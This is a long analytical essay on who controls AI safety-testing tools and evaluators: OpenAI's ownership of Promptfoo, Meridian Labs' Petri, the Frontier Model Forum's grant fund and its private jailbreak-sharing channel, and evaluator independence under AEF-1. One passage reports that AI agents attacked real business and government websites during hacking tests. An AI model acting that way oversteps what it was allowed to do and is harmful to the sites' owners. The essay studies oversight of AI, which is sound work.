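Many users copy the examples in documentation. In *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, outside researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. They also read transcripts themselves and cross-checked them with OpenAI's Codex. A user who follows Meridian's examples also pays Anthropic for two of the three models. The sums are probably trivial to Anthropic, but a nonprofit that wants to look neutral could easily rotate the models in its documentation.

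Meridian Labs acknowledges that picking the right models matters more than any other setting. *Measuring eval awareness* illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. It reports a test in which a judge was shown pairs of transcripts and asked which looked more realistic, then asked again with the order swapped, which should not have changed the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, a transcript's win rate shifted by 30 to 43 percentage points depending on its position. With Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same company, the shift was 7 to 9 points. The test compared realism, which is not Petri's ordinary scoring, and it shows a bias towards position rather than towards Claude.

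Meridian advises users to look at differences between runs instead of absolute scores. This cancels out a judge's harshness if it applies equally to every model, but not a judge's leniency towards models from its own family. Suppose Claude and another model both deserve a 4 for deception, where lower is better, and a Claude judge gives Claude a 3. The one-point difference is then entirely bias. Nobody has shown that this happens in Petri, but Arena found that AI judges favoured their own answers. A user can check for this bias cheaply by having another company's model score the same transcripts.

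### What an open licence protects

Promptfoo uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. If OpenAI put later versions under a stricter licence, users could keep using and developing the last free one. But the licence doesn't require OpenAI to share what it adds, so the company can build better attacks into Frontier and leave them out of the public version.

The code is only part of what users depend on.

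| What users depend on | Promptfoo | Petri | What outsiders can do without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | OpenAI | Meridian Labs | Copy, inspect and continue it |
| Maintainers' time | OpenAI employs them | Meridian Labs and AISI | Find and pay their own |
| Choice of official tests | OpenAI | Meridian Labs | Add tests to their own copy |
| Hosted services and stored results | OpenAI | Users keep results on their own computers | Nothing |
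| The trusted name | OpenAI | Meridian Labs uses it | Start again under another name |

Maintenance is the hardest to replace, because AI companies constantly change their models and interfaces, and a testing tool soon stops working if nobody updates it. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, a separate open library of AI tests, has government institutes among its users, yet its maintainers have had to look for money on the funding site Manifund. Generality Labs also controls which tests go into the library, because it now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. There are good reasons for this, such as keeping out poor work. Outsiders can still copy the library, but they can't add a test to the version that everyone uses.

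Stored results are more sensitive. Promptfoo's basic tests run on the user's own computer, and the company says prompts never leave it. The paid product adds team accounts and audit records, and Promptfoo's *Release Notes* show that since September 2025 the tool has shared results automatically once a user connects it to Promptfoo's cloud. A stored report can list attacks that work on a customer's product. OpenAI now owns the company that holds these reports, and if a customer's product runs on Claude or Gemini, the report also shows where a competitor's model is weak. Scale's customers faced a similar problem after Meta's investment, but Scale promised to keep their data from Meta. The announcements by OpenAI and by Promptfoo's founders contain no such promise, though existing contracts may restrict what OpenAI can do with the reports.

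Hosted services can also close. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own online testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Working with evals*, Evals would become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to re-create their tests by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones. One customer, cboisen, wrote in *Deprecation notice* that they couldn't find an export button the guide had mentioned.

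### When the owner decides when to publish an attack

Suppose OpenAI's staff discover a new attack that succeeds in 40% of attempts on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company would need six weeks after learning of the attack to reduce that rate to 5%. OpenAI also decides when Promptfoo will include a test for the attack.

If OpenAI tells the others immediately, all three finish their repairs together, and OpenAI can then publish the test without harming anyone. If it waits until its own repair is ready, anyone who compares models over the next six weeks will see 5% for OpenAI and 40% for its competitors. Those numbers would be correct, and a company choosing a supplier then would reasonably pick OpenAI.

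OpenAI would also have a respectable excuse. Security researchers normally hold back the details of an attack until the maker of the software has had time to fix it, because publication helps criminals too. But in this case only OpenAI would get that time. The open licence wouldn't solve this, because nobody can copy an unpublished test. An outsider might find the same attack and add it to a separate copy of Promptfoo, but most users would never see it. In the inequality G > p × L, the chance of detection p is close to zero, because only OpenAI knows when it found the attack.

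There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. It could make the suspicion much easier to dismiss by giving every affected developer the same notice and publishing the date of discovery with each test.

Meridian sells no model, so it has no comparable reason to wait. The transfer ended Anthropic's control over what Petri includes, but if Anthropic's researchers found a scenario in which Claude behaved badly, they could still decline to contribute it.

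### Whether an AI company should own the tool

Webster and D'Angelo argue that OpenAI gives them more resources and access to research on the models and the systems that run them, so they can catch weaknesses earlier. Petri supports their argument, since it exists because Anthropic paid people to build it and had difficult models to try it on. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A lab that sells agents also loses customers if the agents leak data, so it has a strong interest in tests that find real faults.

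Inside access to OpenAI's systems, though, improves tests of OpenAI's models and does little for a customer who uses Gemini. Much useful testing doesn't need such access. For example, Anthropic produced its first Petri results, including those for its own models, through interfaces open to any paying customer.

An independent nonprofit has to raise money, and it still depends on the labs for access to their models. Meridian warns Petri's users that AI companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which are a large part of the testing. In Adan and colleagues' terms, Meridian now has design authority over Petri, but the labs keep some of the infrastructure authority.

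Giving Petri away also cost Anthropic less, because it was a research tool that Anthropic had given away from the start, while Promptfoo was a business whose investors expected a return. OpenAI could still keep the staff and the Frontier features and place the open-source project, with some funding, under an outside body. That would preserve most of the advantages the founders describe and give competitors a reason to keep using the tool.

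### What has changed since

Promptfoo's code has stayed open and active. In April its front page still showed the MIT licence and listed Anthropic's models among those it could compare. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software packages, recorded a new release on 28 May. The project had logged 8,187 changes by April, and a third party's copy had 8,699 in August. That is about 130 changes a month, compared with an average of more than 230 since 2023. The slowdown may not be real, because the copy could have been out of date.

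The clearest change is in what Promptfoo publishes. It put out 45 articles on its website in 2025, including a safety assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a study of the questions that the Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to answer, and guides to attacking Claude, GPT and Gemini. It published five more in 2026, the last on 12 March, three days after the sale became public, and there were no others by August. Promptfoo may have less use for a blog now that it no longer needs to find customers, and an OpenAI subsidiary that criticised Claude would look partisan. Whatever the reason, the public has lost a source of outside testing of OpenAI's models, and the licence could not have prevented it.

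When OpenAI replaced Evals, it moved its customers from a service on its website to a program they can run on their own machines and use with any company's models. This makes it easier for them to leave OpenAI, but it also makes more of them dependent on a tool that OpenAI controls.

Meridian Labs' early releases of the new version fixed a fault that it traced to Petri's tool descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok had rejected. Outside researchers have also built on Petri, for example in *A multi agent extension for Petri*. The worked examples still use Claude as the auditor, as Anthropic's *Core Concepts* documentation did before the transfer. None of this shows that either tool has begun to treat any company's models differently. Both projects publish every change to their code, so an outsider could check whether new tests catch some companies' models more often than others',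 but couldn't see which tests an owner decided not to publish.

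## Research money and threat information held by the AI companies' own association

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of six large AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It holds the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced models, including the members' own. It also holds a private channel through which members warn each other of attacks and dangerous abilities. Outsiders can read the code of Promptfoo and Petri, but they see very little of how the Forum awards grants or what members share through the channel.

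### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. It does not lobby. Its stated purpose is to identify good safety practices, advance research, and help companies, governments and academics share information, mainly about severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

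The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member from each company. Four of the six worked in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. That is normal for a trade association, but the Forum also manages money for research that could embarrass its members, and public affairs jobs usually include protecting the company's reputation.

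In October 2023, the Forum promised to set up an Advisory Board within months so that outsiders with a range of perspectives could guide its strategy. Its current description of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the members' board.

### Who chose the research

The four founding companies announced the AI Safety Fund that same October, with more than $10 million from themselves and four donors: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The money was mainly for developing new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named an outside body, the Meridian Institute, as administrator. (It is unrelated to Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri.) A committee of independent experts, experienced grant-makers and experts from AI companies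 would advise the institute.

The contributors therefore had input from the start. An expert from Google can tell a committee that a proposed test is technically naive, but can also steer it away from Google's weak points. The announcement did not specify how many seats the companies would have, or whether their experts would recuse themselves when a proposal concerned their employer's models.

Meridian picked the first grantees by invitation, as it explained in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It would fund only research on models already deployed. This protected the companies' unreleased products, but the Fund could not pay for testing before release, when a bad result is most useful.

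In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the Fund directly ever since.

| | Under the Meridian Institute | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $4 million to 12 recipients | More than $5.2 million to 11 recipients |
| Topics | Biosafety tests, other dangerous abilities, deceptive AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |
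| Who advised | A committee that included AI company experts | Not stated |
| How grantees were found | By invitation, with open calls planned | Not stated |
| Recusal rules | Not stated | Not stated |

The Forum awarded the second round in November 2025. Some of the selection may have begun under Meridian, which had advertised an upcoming funding opportunity a year earlier. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks, but the page doesn't name who decides what is urgent. Neither that page nor the annual report contains selection criteria, recusal rules or the names of the people who choose grantees.

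The companies' association now chooses who gets money to test the companies' models, and the public can't tell what restrains it. Nobody has shown that it denied anyone a grant in order to protect a member, and the Fund has supported work that could make its contributors look bad. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used a grant to build a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, and a developer whose model scores well on it has a safety problem. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons.

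The sums are also modest. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and the Forum now puts the whole Fund at $12 million, so at most about $2.8 million remains. The change of manager matters more as a precedent than for the money involved. When the independent administrator closed, control passed to the association of the companies that had provided much of the money, and the Forum mentions no search for another independent body in its published account.

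### What members tell each other

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers.

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, along with clues to who is responsible.
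- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members may receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses.

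Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In this practice, a competitor violates the terms of service by collecting a model's answers in bulk, then trains its own model on them.

Distillation raises safety concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the copies acquire the original's abilities without reliably acquiring its safeguards, and that a developer can't monitor a copy that anyone can download. Distillation also produces cheap competitors. A channel that members built to protect the public therefore now also protects their sales, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose members are serving when they choose what to share.

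### What the law lets competitors share

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, and exchanging commercial plans can be a step towards such an agreement. In late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026).

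Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. According to the Just Security article, company lawyers are often reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, because legal review takes time and the answer depends on the facts of each case.

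The nearest official guidance is a 2014 statement on ordinary cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered material such as attack signatures, but not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. By that standard, a collection of jailbreaks looks fairly safe to share. News that a competitor's unreleased model has acquired a dangerous ability is riskier, because it also reveals how far the competitor has got. An agreement to delay releases goes well beyond anything the statement covered.

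Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced a bill in July 2026 to protect information sharing and coordinated delays when they address listed security risks. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would also need internal controls on other uses of what it learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

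The Just Security article says these safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". It discloses that its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors. The article seems too confident about everyday exchanges, since the duty to notify applies to delays. If two members used a security discussion to compare product plans, an enforcer would first have to learn of the discussion.

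Current and former officials are also sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needs none for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). Lehane's statement makes it harder to blame antitrust law whenever the companies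 fail to share information, though a company as large as OpenAI can take more legal risk than a startup.

### A closed circle and the people outside it

Security is a good reason to keep the channel closed. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and publishing it before developers have repaired their models would let criminals use it. Each additional recipient could also leak it. Companies would share less if they expected their admissions to become public, and because the agreement is voluntary, a member can already keep an embarrassing discovery from the other five.

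But the association leaves out developers whose models face the same attacks. SpaceX's AI business is not a member, and neither is any startup. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. When a member reports a jailbreak, six companies can start work on a repair, while a smaller developer may hear of the weakness only after someone has exploited it. A buyer who compares models in the meantime will rightly find the members' products safer, as in the example of a delayed Promptfoo test, except that six competitors benefit instead of one.

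This unequal access is a published rule, whereas critics of Chatbot Arena had to infer unequal access from data. The rule is not evidence that members use the channel to hurt outsiders. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so SpaceX would benefit sooner than a startup would.

Most people could do nothing with a jailbreak, but they might want to know that a product they use has a serious weakness. Some of this information is made public. Anthropic has published several jailbreaks, OpenAI publishes reports on misuse, and the Forum has helped alert researchers at other companies to the findings. The Forum has published three general notices about the rest since March 2025. They describe the kinds of information that members share, but don't give the number of warnings, how quickly members acted on them, or whether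 anyone told the government. In its May 2026 brief on sharing and reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes government briefings as voluntary for developers, on terms that both sides agree. Six companies could therefore know about a dangerous ability under this arrangement while regulators did not, unless some other rule required a report.

The Forum could, without helping attackers, publish yearly totals for each category and the typical delay before affected non-members received a warning.

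The association has been more open about method. In November 2026 it released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four ratings from 0 to 3: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first rating matters most and limits the final grade. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a zero on that rating, so the same jailbreak will earn a lower grade as dangerous abilities become common. That makes sense for a team deciding what to repair first, but it also suits developers, who could report fewer serious jailbreaks without fixing any. Because the scale is public, outsiders can at least object to this.

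### A common fund to pay evaluators

The AI Safety Fund pays for research. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund, to pay for inspections of particular models. Evaluators now mostly carry out these inspections at the invitation or expense of the companies they inspect. An association that German businesses founded to inspect steam boilers, after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, inspired the proposal. It became the first TÜV, the type of body that now inspects German cars.

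The Forum would provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. Each leading company would then contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is $9.5 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money.

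Koivula and Tlaie cited the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. Their piece was published on 31 July 2025, the month after Meridian announced its closure. A new fund would need a rule on who takes over if its administrator fails, and that rule would have to exclude the contributors' own association.

Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying. An irrevocable trust solves only part of this problem. Meta put $130 million into such a trust to fund six years of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, and it can't dismiss a board member without the consent of separate trustees. But the board still depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low.

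### One company's payment, step by step

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and three co-authors, proposes making payment compulsory. One of its models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors. The law requires public companies to pay fees to support the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its finances.

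In the proposed design, a law would require AI companies to pay in advance into a pooled fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator.

Suppose a developer owes this fund $10 million a year. The right-hand column lists what it could still do to influence the result.

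| Stage | What the design requires | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the fee | Fees rise with the number of model families, major changes and the difficulty of testing; a public body approves them | Lobby for a low fee, or describe a new model as a minor update |
| Collecting | Payment in advance, with legal enforcement and a reserve | Contest the bill in court |
| Dividing the money | Separate accounts for evaluations, retesting, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration | Press the public body to keep the budget small |
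| Choosing an evaluator | A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules compares bids, on quality before price | Give technical advice on the request for bids, and object to the evaluator chosen |
| Testing | The evaluator writes its plan in advance; an arbitrator settles disputes over access | Supply information slowly or incompletely |
| Paying | Payment follows completed stages of work, whatever the findings | Delay the work, and so the payment |
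| Reporting | The company may reply, and a second evaluator can review disputed findings | Dispute findings, and keep confidential details out of the public statement |
| Afterwards | Evaluators may not sell advice to companies they evaluate | Offer the evaluator's staff jobs |

The right to object is a weakness. If two of six qualified evaluators are lenient and assignments are random, a developer has a 33% chance of getting a lenient one. If it disqualifies two of the strict ones by documenting conflicts of interest, four evaluators remain and its chance rises to 50%. That is still much better than letting the developer pick, which would raise the chance to nearly 100%. The objections may also be valid, because few people are qualified for this work and many of them have ties to the companies. The administrator could discourage tactical objections by publishing how many each company makes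 and against whom.

Payment by stages has a similar weakness. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward a favourable report, and evaluators earn no bonus for finding more faults. But in the paper's example, the first payment comes when data collection is complete, which depends on the developer's cooperation. A small evaluator with salaries to pay might accept weaker evidence to reach that payment. The fund could fix this by paying evaluators for time lost to the developer's delays and billing the developer.

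Information is the hardest thing to remove from the developer's control, because the developer runs the model and keeps the records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass an evaluation by withholding evidence. This would work well if buyers and regulators treated "insufficient evidence" as bad news. If most reports gave that result, buyers and regulators would probably learn to ignore it.

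The paper's authors also have an interest in the scheme. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and two of them organise a forum that develops testing methods, the kind of work one of the five accounts would fund. They disclose the forum in a footnote. Their interest doesn't weaken their argument about who should control the money, but it is a reason for someone else to estimate how much is needed.

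Most of the institutions in this design don't exist yet, and creating them would take legislation. The Forum could follow another of the paper's examples, the Health Effects Institute, without a new law. The institute studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and two committees assess its projects, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Two small committees of that kind, with published names and recusal rules, would be enough for the $2.8 million or less that remains in the AI Safety Fund.

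## Outside evaluators with inside access, and their independence standard

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests its models or safety practices. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator with nearly the same access inside the developer as an employee. Both see things that few other outsiders can, so the public has to take much of what they report on trust. They also need the developer's permission to return. A pooled fund could end the developer's control over an evaluator's pay, but the developer would still control access.

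### The promises of autumn 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in an essay. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he proposed "embedded evaluators who have employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents" and urged other companies to do the same.

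Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and announced its first phase of embedded assessments in November.

More companies made a weaker promise. In late September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A yearly visit from an auditor would seem to satisfy that wording. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the document's steps as voluntary.

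The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, bring in independent methods and add expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", and at present the developer usually decides when they are appropriate.

### What an evaluator holds

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project began before the promise to embed evaluators and is separate from it, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, called the project a good illustration of why the company wants embedded evaluators.

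In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, and had interviewed researchers. A German translation of METR's report, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists data on training methods, computing power and forecasts for future models.

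A competitor would pay well for this information, and so would an investor, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An evaluator's employee could also take some of it to their next job. There is no sign that anyone at METR has misused the information.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that most METR staff cannot see. The policy also covers METR's funding and its relations with AI companies, so some facts that would help outsiders judge its independence may be confidential.

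Evaluators might misuse a developer's secrets, but they could also have them stolen. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key earlier in 2026 that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each additional evaluator increases the risk of a leak, which is a good reason for a company to admit only a few, but a company that would rather admit none could also use it as an excuse.

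### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and state whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers still learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. They also saw an estimate, based on benchmark scores, of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether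 the acceleration will continue. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

The second reason is hard to dismiss but also hard to test, and a company could use it to withhold almost any fact about its research. METR's right to disclose that a redaction mattered is therefore valuable, because it lets readers know that the report's conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

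It is also hard to tell from the result whether METR favoured Anthropic, because a doubling of speed both alarms people who fear losing control of AI and attracts potential investors. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. Version 1 dates from December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's founding members as Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a leaderboard project at Princeton, and Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri. The Forum now has twelve members.

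Conrad Stosz, the first-named author of AEF-1, chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own independence. They probably knew more than anyone else about how companies obstruct evaluations, but they also had reason to avoid rules that the Forum's members would fail. The European AI Office, which does not have to meet the standard, has endorsed key provisions.

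AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions on access and analysis. Its clauses on independence appear in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, an article by a critic, Bak-Coleman (2026). The last column of the table applies each requirement to METR's work at Anthropic.

| Requirement | What AEF-1 asks for | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
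|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended queries to the model, ideally a view of its internal workings | Internal data that METR called unprecedented, and interviews |
| Resources | Enough computing power and time to explore and to repeat tests | About eleven weeks |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence |
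| Transparency | Openness about methods | An account of the process and a table of missing evidence |
| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | No money from AI companies, but free use of their models |
| Conflict policy (section 2.3) | The evaluator publishes a conflict of interest policy and follows it | A published policy |
| Disclosure (section 2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | One evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job |

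METR's work fits least well with the standard's requirement of analytic autonomy, because METR could state its conclusions but could not always publish its reasons for them. A standard that gives the evaluator control over how results are presented should specify how much a developer may remove. Banning all redaction would be unwise, because developers would then show evaluators less. A workable minimum would be the right METR had to disclose that a redaction affected the findings.

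As Adan and colleagues point out, AEF-1 also can't help an evaluator that no company invited, because it only applies to evaluations that take place.

### How Transluce applies the standard

Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. Its policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, is meant to satisfy section 2.3. Transluce refuses any funding whose terms would give the funder editorial control or forbid a line of research. It may sell evaluations to AI developers if both sides disclose the payment, but it had sold none by November. It also accepts free computing credits and discloses them in the research that uses them.

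Every year, Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave nothing. The donors can't direct how Transluce spends the money, though they can stop giving.

Together, people who worked for companies Transluce may evaluate supplied 38% of its revenue. Their influence depends partly on the number of donors, which is not in the policy. If 40 Anthropic employees gave equal amounts, each supplied 0.8% of the revenue, and Transluce could offend any one of them with little risk to its income. If a single employee gave the whole 32%, offending that person could put all of that 32% at risk. Transluce could clear this up by publishing the size of its largest gift, without the donor's name.

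The figures also leave out some people with similar interests, because a "developer employee" is someone who worked for the developer at the time of the donation. Someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not count towards the 32%.

If Transluce evaluates a new OpenAI model, the staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee the work must report potential conflicts. Anyone who works for OpenAI or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant, must stand aside. When Transluce publishes the results, it must disclose funding from OpenAI, its immediate competitors and the employees of both, including the Anthropic donations.

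An evaluator with a large holding in Anthropic would not automatically be recused from evaluating OpenAI, even though Anthropic might gain from a harsh report. Transluce could still choose to recuse that person or have someone else check the work. The policy also doesn't define "significant".

Transluce as an organisation holds no equity in AI developers, nor any other asset tied directly to their value. This is stricter than the policy of Epoch AI, which invests part of its funds in AI stocks. The ban does not cover donors or staff, though staff come under the recusal rule.

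### Jobs before and after an evaluation

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in November that AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and evaluators form one network through which money and staff move freely. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he published a second article on what he considers the standard's loopholes.

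The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month or hopes to join it soon can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals require more disclosure. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman is right about the question, but section 2.4 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, and a pending job offer is plainly one. An evaluator who concealed an offer could answer the question truthfully but would still break that rule. The question is still a weakness, because busy people tend to answer only what a form asks.

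Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its report, which Bak-Coleman links to, even though the checklist question didn't require it. His other examples concern past work. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on the same model. A researcher who left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

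These ties are not evidence that any finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his examples don't support a claim that strong. His argument is stronger when he applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Most outsiders probably would trust it less if they learned that an assessor was hoping to be hired by the company, unless that person had played only a small part.

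Past jobs and future jobs call for different rules. Someone who used to work at OpenAI knows where to look for problems, and a four-year ban would exclude many of the people best able to do this work. Disclosing the past job takes almost no effort. Someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic wants something from the company now, so recusal from the day the talks begin would be reasonable. The evaluating organization would lose that person for one project.

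### Competitors, relatives and friends

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching that clause, although section 2.4 would require disclosure of any shares OpenAI held. The bodies that write American heart-treatment guidelines are stricter. They let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

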